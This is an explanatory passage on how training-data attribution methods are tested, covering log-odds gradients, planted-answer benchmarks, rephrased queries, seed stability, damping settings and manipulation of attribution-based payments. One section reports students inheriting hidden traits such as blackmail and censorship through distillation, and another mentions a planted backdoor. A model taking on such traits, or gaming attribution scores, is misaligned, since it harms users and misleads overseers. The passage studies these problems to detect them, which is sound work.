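Taking the top tokens helps only if the important tokens have high scores to begin with, and the usual loss works against this. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. The negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], has a gradient in the same direction but of a different size:

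∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. The factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.8 when p is 0.2, so the less expected token counts 80 times as much, other things being equal. But the better a model has learned a fact, the more confidently it predicts the token that expresses the fact, and the less that token adds to the score. This probably contributes to the damage from repetition, since the model gets more training on the answer from 50 documents than from one.

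In one Routing Rules document, item names scored highest under the ordinary loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under the log-odds, the highest scores went to the outcome words, which match the answer to the query, and the document rose to 12th.

For Grad-Dot on Function Bindings, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the two changes had these effects on recall:

| Loss used for gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
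|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, −log p | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The starting value of 0.01 is what a random ranking would achieve, since 50 of the 5,000 documents are correct. Averaged over all settings, the two changes together raised recall for six methods, with gains ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for Grad-Dot.

The improvement must come from the training-document side of the calculation, because each CATT query has a single answer token, and for a single query the log-odds and the loss give the same ranking, as in the FashionMNIST test. The result therefore differs from the earlier finding that TracIn improves when it measures the logit instead of the loss on the query.

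TRAK already uses the log-odds, but then multiplies by 1 − p, the last factor in its formula in the table of methods. Yu and colleagues found that dropping this factor helped, which they take as a sign that the model's confidence suppresses the evidence. Confidence may not explain everything, though, because TracIn and SOURCE also did badly with the ordinary loss, even though they use gradients or approximate updates from earlier in training, when the model was presumably less sure of the facts.

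Training follows the gradient of the ordinary loss, so a token that the model already predicts confidently would have little effect in the next step. A low score can therefore be accurate about the effect of one more training step on a document, but useless for finding where the model learned the fact. A tail-patch test takes such a step, so it would presumably favour the ordinary loss. Deng and colleagues complain that influence functions give almost no weight to examples the model fits well. This complaint looked debatable earlier, but it is justified for users who want to find a source.

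Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test, in case they had merely fitted their scores to CATT's answer key. They used FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts, removed the documents each method ranked highest, and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest removal, switching to log-odds made accuracy fall by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK. With both changes, accuracy fell by 23% instead of 7% for Grad-Dot and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC.

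Nearly all of this came from the log-odds. With the log-odds in use, restricting the score to the top ten tokens changed the fall by at most six points, sometimes for the worse. The best number of tokens also differed between CATT's own tasks, with Routing Rules needing more than Function Bindings, and a user without an answer key has no obvious way to choose it. The recommendation to change the loss is therefore better supported than the recommendation to restrict the tokens.

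### Removing grammar and facts from the training data

Invented facts give a clean answer key, but a model learns them in a short round of fine-tuning on documents written for the test. Sindlinger and colleagues wanted an answer key for ordinary pretraining text. They chose a property of the text, such as a grammatical construction, and used a filter to find every sentence that had it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model shows the corresponding ability, those sentences are the planted answer.

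They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four constructions with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and ranked the training sentences by subtracting influences as described earlier. For the models trained on the most data, the table gives the best precision at 10 among GradSim (a form of gradient similarity), TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction).

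| Property | Correct | Incorrect | Best precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Paris is in France | Paris is in Germany | 35% |
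| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | Paris is in Germany | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. This is some evidence that correcting for curvature helps, though it comes from a single training run at each data size.

BM25 had perfect precision on reflexives, but it only had to match one word. Subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" from the score for "The boy hurt himself" cancels every word except the reflexive, so BM25 returns sentences that contain "himself". For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the name of the answer. If the answer is France, a sentence that mentions France without Paris scores about as well as one that mentions both. BM25 did considerably better on facts without the subtraction.

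The subtraction also makes the results a little optimistic for everyday use, because it requires a matching wrong sentence and knowing which of the two is right. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave much the same results for existential "there", question word order and facts, but not for reflexives and words that need a negative.

These percentages need to be read with caution because they depend on how well the filtering worked. At the two largest data sizes, removing the relevant sentences pushed accuracy down to chance or below for every construction except existential "there". The larger models could still largely handle that construction without the sentences that the filter caught, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some noisy examples. The construction with the highest precision in the table therefore has the least complete answer key, and some of the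 sentences counted as wrong for it may be right.

On question word order, the full model was right on only 58.7% of the pairs and the filtered model on 44.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis kept only pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. If the two models' successes were independent, about a third of all pairs would meet this criterion without either model having learned anything about the construction. Sindlinger and colleagues call the criterion loose, and report that other definitions of "learned" did not change their conclusions.

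A model could rarely pass the test for a fact by luck, because it had to rank the right answer first among about 30 candidates under three different phrasings. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they found that mentioned both of its entities, such as Paris and France. They also deleted sentences that mentioned just one of them, unless that entity was very common. Of 601 facts that the mixed corpus supported, the full model knew 18.8%, or about 113, and the filtered model failed on only 52 of those. On Wikipedia, the full model knew about 660 facts and the filtered one failed on 261. Surprisingly, in both cases the filtered model still knew more than half of the facts the full model knew, even though nearly all the sentences that could have stated them had been removed.

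Some of these facts may have survived because of missed aliases or good guesses from general patterns. Either way, fact-tracing labels on ordinary data can be wrong about which sentences the model needed. For a surviving fact about Paris and France, for example, it would have been wrong to label the sentences that mention both as necessary.

### Is indirect evidence a mistake?

Precision of 30% means that seven of the ten top-ranked sentences lack the planted property. Sindlinger and colleagues examined such sentences for K-FAC and found that, for the constructions, most contained part of the pattern. A query about "the boy hurt himself" might return a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but does match "his" to "boy". For words that need a negative, such as "anymore", some of the retrieved sentences had only a negation and others only such a word.

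For factual queries to the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned just one of the two entities, and only 19% mentioned both. Some expressed the same relation about a different entity, such as a sentence on the capital of Germany for a query about the capital of France. And 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Counting all of these as errors assumes that a model learns a property only from examples that display it in full. Other experiments reviewed by Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that this is often false. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and the model still generalised to them from related constructions. But when Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training data, their models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect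 ones.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena. They removed the most influential sentences that did not match the filter for a phenomenon, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing a random set of the same size. So at least some of the sentences that a planted-answer test would mark as wrong did influence the model, and in those cases the answer key is wrong.

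The same defence doesn't cover every unexpected sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight. That fragment most likely ranks high because of the rescaling, not because the model learned much from it. The partial patterns also need a baseline, since negation and words like "his" are common in English and a method that picked sentences at random would find some of them too.

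Planted-answer tests are better at revealing what a method misses than what it wrongly includes. Filtering shows that the planted examples as a group made a difference, but other examples may have mattered too. If a method ranks none of the planted examples highly, it has overlooked something that mattered. If it mixes them with other examples, the tester has to remove those other examples and retrain before calling them mistakes. This takes one more round of training for each method, but only for the disputed examples.

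The tester should also choose the planted content with this problem in mind. An arbitrary link between a new token and a value, as in Function Bindings, leaves little room for indirect evidence about the value, while a grammatical pattern such as reflexives leaves a lot. Low precision on reflexives should therefore count less against a method than low precision on Function Bindings.

### Rephrased questions

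The queries in these tests are short and clear, but people often ask for the same information in a roundabout way. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how changes in wording affect source tracing. They generated FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and continued the pretraining of nine language models on it. The models had between one and eight billion parameters. For each article, the researchers wrote five short-answer questions that the models did not see in training.

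FakeWiki also contains several versions of each article. Some are paraphrases and others place the same facts in a new context, and both count as correct sources. The hardest test comes from anti-documents, which keep an article's topic, name and much of its wording but omit or alter the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only matches topics will rank them highly.

The table shows recall at 10, averaged over the nine models. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier use the easier definition, so a query counts as a success if any correct version of the article is in the top ten. SteerFuse combines text similarity with the model's activations. ScoringModel is a ranking network that Li et al. trained on examples with known sources.

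| How the question is asked | Best of 11 retrieval methods | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly or in several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The first column makes retrieval look better than any single method was, because it reports whichever of the 11 methods did best for each model and kind of question, and no method was best everywhere. On Qwen3-8B, one text-embedding method that searched with both the question and the answer found a source for 43% of direct questions but only 17% of those with replaced words. When it searched with the answer alone, it found a source for 31% of direct questions and 43% of those with replaced words, so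 the replaced words in the question evidently made the search less accurate.

A test with only direct questions would therefore overstate how well these methods trace answers in practice. The size of the drop is harder to interpret for indirect questions, because a model that misunderstands a convoluted question may give an answer that no article supports, and then no ranking of the articles is correct. To distinguish this from a failure of attribution, the tester would have to separately score the questions that the model answered correctly.

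ScoringModel's lead also depends on labeled data. It learned from 80% of the articles, with their sources marked, and the test used the other 20%. A developer with a real model and an ordinary corpus usually has no such labels. SteerFuse does not need them, but combining activations with text similarity improved recall by only two points on average over the better of the two alone.

The 11 retrieval methods don't include BM25. The study also tests no gradient-based methods, so it can't show whether those cope better with rephrasing. It treats influence as a separate, causal question, and describes a highly ranked document as evidence that a source supports the answer, not as proof that the document caused it. FakeWiki tests whether methods can find documents that state a fact, even though its models were trained on those documents. For example, an anti-document may have taught the model a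 good deal about the fictional person, but the benchmark counts it as a wrong answer, which is right for an auditor who wants to verify a claim.

### Traits spread across the whole dataset

All these designs assume that a limited number of training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. That is doubtful for some traits that a student model picks up in distillation, when it trains on a teacher model's responses. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) cites work by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another in this way. Filtering out the responses that openly display a trait doesn't always stop the student from picking it up.

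Rosser and colleagues use Phantom Transfer, which provides one set of responses from a teacher with a planted trait and another from a clean teacher. They note that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when the trait is obvious from the text. The task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset. One of their methods, GradDiff, therefore tries to identify the planted trait, without being told what it is, before anyone looks for the documents that carry it.

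Precision at k is uninformative in this situation. Suppose 10,000 responses all come from the teacher with the trait, and each contributes a ten-thousandth of the effect. All are planted examples, so any ten have a precision of 100%, even if chosen at random. Yet removing those ten would make no measurable difference, much as with the generated images that didn't depend on any one artist.

But a failed filter doesn't prove that a trait is spread this evenly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* examines three traits that Gemini acquired in supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering often had surprisingly little effect. However, two of the traits disappeared when a different teacher model answered small sets of prompts, but not when the same prompts were dropped. Changing a small part of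 the data was therefore enough to change the behaviour, provided that the new responses gave the student something else to learn. Deletion may fail because the student can still learn the trait from the remaining responses and has no examples of the alternative.

For traits like these, the tester can replace a growing share of the responses, in the method's ranked order, with the clean teacher's responses to the same prompts, and retrain at each stage. If the trait fades much faster than with random replacement, the method has found examples that matter more than the rest. If it fades at the same rate, the result is as ambiguous as the ties with random removal in Rosser and Lee's filtering tests, unless a second method beats random replacement.

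## Dependence on the model, stability and resistance to manipulation

Retraining tests and planted answers compare attribution scores with a reference that takes work to build. An easier kind of test is to change one thing and check whether the scores respond as they should. Scores should change when the tester replaces the trained model with an untrained one or uses a different query, but they should change little when only the random seed is different. When money depends on the scores, a supplier or developer should not be able to change them at will.

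### Replacing the trained model with a random one

The model randomisation test computes the scores twice, once with the trained model and once with a copy that still has its random starting parameters. Hanawa and colleagues, who took the test from research on feature attribution, measure the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A method passes if the correlation is near zero. A method that ignores the model has a correlation of 1, so similarity between raw inputs fails, and BM25 would too. Some similarity measures that use the network also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two of the six datasets, probably because even a random network tends to give similar inputs similar representations.

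Influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos all passed, but random numbers would pass too. A useful control is the correlation between the scores from two trained models. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan K and Søgaard, 2021) compared digit classifiers that differed only in their initial parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.014 between their influence-function scores. When two trained models agree so little, a near-zero correlation between a trained and an untrained model cannot show what training contributed. For Grad-Cos, the correlation between trained models was 0.867, so its pass is much more informative. A tester should report both the correlation between trained models and the correlation between a trained and an untrained model.

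Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the randomisation test on BERT. On MNLI, every method's correlation was within 0.06 of zero. On SST-2, it was −0.296 for influence functions, −0.290 for Grad-Dot and −0.217 for representer points, compared with −0.021 for Grad-Cos. They suggest that gradient methods that don't rescale gradients to equal length may be inferior. The test is weak support for this, because a negative correlation still means that the ranking depends on training. Dot-product similarity had the best result, at 0.005, yet removing its top 500 examples lowered the model's confidence about as much as removing the top 500 from influence functions or Grad-Dot.

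### Evidence from the query's own class

The other two tests by Hanawa and colleagues concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must belong to the class the model predicted for the query. They reason that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and an explanation such as "this is a cat because that dog looked similar" seems like a mistake even when the prediction is right.

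The identical subclass test is stricter. The tester randomly merges the original classes into two new ones, trains a model on the new labels, and checks whether the top-ranked example shares the query's original class. If cats and frogs are both in new class A, the top-ranked example for a cat should be another cat. The table averages success rates over the experiments on images, text and tabular data. Relative influence is a version of the influence function that replaces the dot product with a cosine.

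| Method | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw inputs | Failed | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine similarity, last layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 58% | 28% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | Passed | 78% | 66% |
| Grad-Dot | Passed | 70% | 40% |
| Grad-Cos | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

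The methods that did badly are mostly dot products, which grow with the length of the vectors. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A training image of the right class whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient gets a dot product of 0.9. An unrelated image whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 gets 2, so it ranks higher. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few images with very large gradients ranked first for many different queries, whatever the class. Using the cosine instead removes the effect of length.

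Grad-Cos has a second advantage on the class test. For logistic regression, its score splits into two factors:

Grad-Cos(z, q) = cos(r(z), r(q)) × cos(x(z), x(q))

Here x is the input and r is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The residual is negative for the labelled class and positive for the others, so the residuals of two examples with the same label always have a positive cosine. For example, a query in class 1 with predicted probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training example from class 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and its cosine with the query's residual is 0.996. A training example from class 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.84.

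The near-perfect result therefore comes partly from the formula, which contains the label. A rule that gives 1 to every training example with the predicted label and 0 to the others would score 100% without any information about influence. On the subclass test the label doesn't help, and Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor alone did no better than chance there. But that test mostly rewards resemblance, since the cosine of raw inputs, which ignores the model, reached 62%, almost as high as the cosine of last-layer representations.

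K and Søgaard object that both tests assume good evidence comes from the query's own class. Training a model to recognise strings containing the letter "a" requires strings without it just as much as strings with it. An example from another class can also determine where the boundary between the classes lies, so that removing it changes the prediction more than removing a typical example from the query's class. The same objection applies to requiring that an exact copy of the query rank first, because the copy may have had almost no effect if the model would classify the query correctly without it.

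The objection is right about faithfulness, which Hanawa and colleagues did not intend the class tests to measure. But when training examples are shown to users as explanations, giving a dog as the reason for "cat" is a problem whatever caused the prediction. The class tests are of little use to a developer looking for data to remove. Without the Hessian, Koh and Liang's formula marked every training 7 as helpful to a test 7. That result fits the class test, but it missed the unusual 7s that did harm.

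This defence is too generous to the influence function's 37%, because the same few images kept appearing, whereas contrasting evidence should differ from query to query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues saw similar repetition in BERT, where high-loss training examples dominated the influence rankings for many queries. A tester can check for this without class labels by counting how often each training example appears in the evidence sets of unrelated queries. Some repetition may be correct, since a badly mislabelled example can affect many predictions. A few retraining runs without the most frequent examples would therefore be a sensible follow-up.

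### Changing only the seed

K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks on about 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 or the letters A and B. They changed the initial parameters, the order of the data or the batch size, keeping everything else the same, and compared the scores for 200 queries. The table gives rank correlations for the digits, and the last column shows how much of the top-ranked tenth of the training set stayed the same when the initial parameters changed. Two randomly chosen tenths would share 10% of their images on average.

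| Method | New initial parameters | New data order | New batch size | Shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn, idealised | 0.69 | 0.43 | – | 55% |
| TracInCP | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 59% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 55% |

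K and Søgaard describe all of these methods as extremely sensitive, which seems too strong for the last four rows, at least for the ranking as a whole. But users usually see only the top of the ranking, where a new seed replaced around 40% of the examples even for the most stable methods.

Idealised TracIn depends most on data order because it credits an example with the fall in loss at the step that used it. If two examples teach the same thing, the one that comes first gets the credit. TracInCP compares both examples at the same checkpoints and scores them about equally.

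Averaging scores over 20 models made most methods much more stable. Between two separate sets of 20 models, the top tenth of training examples overlapped by 82% for TracInCP and 93% for representer points. Averaging did not help influence functions, whose correlation stayed at zero. It can only bring out a component that the models share, and for influence functions it seems that either this component was almost absent or the numerical errors were too large for averaging to reveal it. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly and found that small changes in the damping altered the scores a lot.

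These results may not carry over to other uses of influence scores. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) studied self-influence, a training example's influence on the model's loss on that same example, which people use to find noisy data. The study fine-tuned a question-answering model and a translation model twice, changing the batch size, data order and initial parameters together. Self-influence was considerably more stable than the influence scores in K and Søgaard's experiments, especially when computed from the last layers. One plausible reason is that a mislabelled or garbled example is hard for any model to fit, whereas its effect on the prediction for another example depends on the details of the network.

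### When an unstable score is correct

The leave-one-out row in the table gives the real effects of removing an example and retraining, without approximation, and these effects hardly agree from one seed to the next. If the effects differ between models, a method that describes each model accurately must give different scores too. For example, if every photograph of a boat in a training set shows a hull and water, one network may rely on the hull and another on the water, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. For a picture of a boat on a trailer, an accurate method should then select different training images for the two networks.

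The leave-one-out results also limit how well a stable method can predict effects in a single run. Suppose an example's effect in one run is its average effect plus noise that is independent between runs. The correlation r between two runs is then the share of the variation that comes from the average effects, and a score that ignores the seed can have a correlation of at most √r with any single run. For the digits, the ordinary correlation between runs was 0.043, so even a score equal to the average effects would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with a single run. TracInCP's scores are far too stable to reflect the effects in individual runs, though they could still reflect the average effects.

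In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) asked when a training example's effect exceeds the noise. They trained ten models with a given image and ten without it, kept five checkpoints from each, and tested whether the average change in a test image's loss differed from zero. They did this for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets, one with 150 training images of digits from three classes and the other with 500 training images from CIFAR-10. The table shows average p-values. A p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce an average at least this far from zero. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

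| Data and source of noise | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Attribution scores were noisier for larger models. On the digits, when only the batches varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a fine-tuned vision transformer. Pairs with a clear effect were rare but appeared in most experiments. Nguyen, Seo and Oh recommend trusting attribution scores and testing attribution methods only on such pairs.

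That advice may be stricter than necessary. If removing an image had no effect, the p-values should average about 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests that the test overstates the noise. This is probably because the test compares every model trained with the image to every model trained without it, even though the two groups started from the same sets of initial parameters. Comparing only runs that share a starting point, as Li, Le and colleagues do in their retraining test with matching seeds, would cancel much of the noise. Some effects that look like noise here may therefore be measurable.

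Grad-Cos scores are much more consistent than the effect of removing an image. Nguyen, Seo and Oh call this overconfidence and warn against methods that are stable when the true effect is not. Grad-Cos may look consistent partly because the p-value measures whether a score consistently differs from zero, and the gradients of two similar images can have a small positive cosine in every model. The warning still holds, because users could easily take a consistent score as a sign of a consistent effect.

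No method's average scores correlated meaningfully with the average leave-one-out effects on the digits. For most methods, though not Grad-Cos, the size of the variation in scores did correlate with the size of the variation in those effects. Recomputing scores with a few seeds may therefore help identify the queries and training examples for which retraining results would vary most.

Averaging a data point's effect over training runs also hides differences that matter to users. *f-INE* (2025) gives an example in which removing one point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 percentage point but in only a tenth of runs. The average effect is the same, but no single number can rank the two points correctly for every developer, because the better one to remove depends on how many models the developer will train. A developer who will retrain once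 should remove the first, while one who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, since the chance that at least one run benefits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

As in the tests of MAGIC, whether a new training seed should change the scores depends on whether the user wants to explain one deployed model or predict the average effect of retraining. Either user can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the trained model fixed and repeating only the attribution, with a new random projection for TRAK or new data samples for LiSSA. Any change in the scores is then an error of the method.

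High stability alone does not show that a method's attributions are right, since a method that always listed the training examples in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. In K and Søgaard's experiments, representer points were among the most stable methods. But when they planted a backdoor in the letter dataset, representer points did not single out the poisoned examples, even with scores averaged over 20 models, while Grad-Cos and both versions of TracIn did. A stability measure such as IAEval's is therefore informative only alongside a test of whether the scores are right.

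### Settings of the attribution method

Attribution methods have settings, such as the damping in an influence function, that can matter as much as the seed. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Weiyi Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of TRAK, TracIn, LoGRA and several versions of influence functions, and measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on two image tasks and on GPT-2. Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions. Attribution scores computed from the model after five epochs worked best on MNIST but did badly on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

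Settings also interact. Park, Georgiev and colleagues noticed that TRAK's LDS can fall when it compresses gradients less, even though less compression preserves more information. Weiyi Wang and colleagues found that too little damping caused the fall. With more numbers per gradient, the matrix that TRAK inverts is closer to having no inverse, which amplifies small errors. With suitable damping, less compression gave a higher LDS. TRAK's default in their study was no damping, so a comparison that uses the defaults may underrate TRAK.

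Normally a developer would try several settings and keep the best, but here each trial needs a score such as the LDS, which requires many retrained models. Weiyi Wang and colleagues propose a rule for the damping λ that needs no retraining. Let g be the gradient of the model's output on a query and F an approximation of the Hessian built from the training gradients. They define

tₖ = g · (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g, for k = 1, 2 and 3

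ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃)

and choose the λ for which ξ averages 0.5 over a set of queries. The ratio is easier to understand direction by direction. If F has curvature s in some direction, the inverse multiplies movement in that direction by 1/(s + λ). Algebraically, ξ is the weighted mean of these multipliers divided by their root mean square. It approaches 1 when λ is so large that all directions count equally, as in Grad-Dot, and falls towards 0 when a few nearly flat directions receive enormous multipliers. A value of 0.5 is a compromise between the two.

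In six experiments, the chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often one close to the best available. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the theory behind it concerns influence functions. The value 0.5 was not derived from theory, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. The rule covers only damping. The researchers judged it only by the LDS, so it may not suit someone who cares about the top of the ranking.

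Changing the damping can matter because it also changes the counterfactual that an influence function approximates. Two rankings with different damping can therefore both be accurate, and a user can't tell from the scores whether the counterfactual or the approximation error has changed. Publishing the settings and the rankings for a few reasonable alternatives would at least show which conclusions depend on the settings.

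### Scores for groups of examples

If training examples can replace one another, different models may rely on different examples while learning the same thing. Scores for groups of examples should then be more stable than scores for single examples. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Behavior to Provenance*, using a small tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many synthetic tables how to make predictions on new ones. They generated 5,000 prediction tasks and recorded how they made each one, for example whether it had missing values or a misleading shortcut. They then compared attribution rankings across seeds and checkpoints, first for single tasks and then for kinds of task.

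| Method | Stability, single tasks | Stability, grouped by origin | Removal effect minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

Grouping helped every method, but only modestly, as Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge. If the errors for single tasks were independent, averaging over hundreds of tasks should remove nearly all of them. The small gain suggests that tasks of the same origin share errors, or that some groups have such similar totals that a small error swaps their order.

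The last column shows the effect of retraining without the top-ranked 10% of tasks. It gives the drop in ROC-AUC, a measure of accuracy, on 22 real datasets, minus the drop after removing random tasks. Here the most stable method was also the most faithful, unlike in K and Søgaard's backdoor test. But removing the tasks chosen by representation similarity, which had a fairly good stability of 0.70, did less damage than removing random tasks. The differences are small compared with the variation between random removals of 5% of the tasks, which had a standard deviation of 0.004, so the order of the methods below influence functions is uncertain.

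Scores for groups of training examples also seem fairly stable in language-model pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks how much different domains of text contribute at each stage of training, in models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The broad pattern held across seeds, though data order mattered somewhat more than the initial parameters. Nguyen, Seo and Oh found the reverse for small image networks, so neither source of noise is safe to ignore. The pattern was very different for one of the larger models, whose training run failed. A faithful score should show such a difference, because that model learned differently.

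### When suppliers earn money from their scores

An honest test assumes that nobody is trying to influence the result, but data suppliers have a reason to do so if a developer pays them according to attribution scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Xinhe Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scheme in which the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each query earn a fixed payment. They assume that the developer retrains periodically on mostly the same data, so a supplier can use what it learned in one round to exploit the next. The dishonest supplier may make only slight changes to real data, and it never sees the other suppliers' data, the model's parameters or the attribution scores.

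In the first of the two kinds of attack tested, the supplier knows roughly what the training data looks like and how the developer trains the model. This attack raised the supplier's share of the payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times the original. The second requires only the ability to query the current model, and the table gives its results. Data Shapley, one of the methods, averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the training data.

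| Data and model | Attribution method | Share before | Share after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence functions | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0 |
| Digits, small network | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6 |

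The paper's headline range of 185% to 643% expresses payments as a percentage of the honest amount, so they rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times that amount. Because the total is fixed, the extra money comes from the other suppliers. Random changes of the same size left the share almost unchanged on MNIST and raised it from 0.95% to 1.25% on CIFAR-10, so an honest supplier with slightly noisy data would gain little by accident.

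The attack that only queries the model works because many attribution methods favour outliers. Outliers' large gradients also explain why a few images dominated the rankings in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. Rescaling gradients to equal length, as Grad-Cos does, might therefore reduce the incentive to submit outliers, but the attack study did not test Grad-Cos. Rescaling is unlikely to be a complete defence, because Data Shapley doesn't use gradients and was still vulnerable.

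An inflated score may still be accurate, because the altered examples may really have more influence on the retrained model. In that case the attribution method is correct, and the problem is paying for influence. Xinhe Wang and colleagues measured the payments but not the effect of removing the altered data. A developer could check by retraining without one supplier's contribution and measuring how much worse the model becomes. This takes one set of training runs per supplier, which is practical for a few large suppliers but not for thousands of small ones. It would also undervalue suppliers whose data duplicates someone else's.

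Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, study a different basis for payment, the memorisation score. This is the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. The seller in their study changes only the data on offer, works alone and doesn't know exactly how the platform computes the scores. They report successfully manipulating several substitutes for this score that need little compute, on image classification tasks.

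They also prove a result about when such manipulation is possible. Roughly, a platform that wants to rule it out must accept either a less accurate model or a training procedure with a formal stability guarantee. One such guarantee is differential privacy. It requires that, for any set of possible outcomes, replacing one training example changes the probability from p to at most eᵋp + δ, where ε and δ are small constants. If the guarantee also covers adding or removing an example, it follows that

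memorisation score ≤ eᵋ − 1 + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no example can score above about 0.105, however carefully someone has designed it. But the cap also limits what honest suppliers can earn from rare and valuable examples, so the guarantee protects the payments largely by making individual examples matter less.

### When the party computing the scores is dishonest

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, consider a developer who trains the model, computes the influence functions and wants a particular example to rank highly, perhaps by agreement with its supplier. The developer leaves the training data unchanged and computes the scores correctly, but trains the model to give the desired ranking while remaining about as accurate as an honestly trained one.

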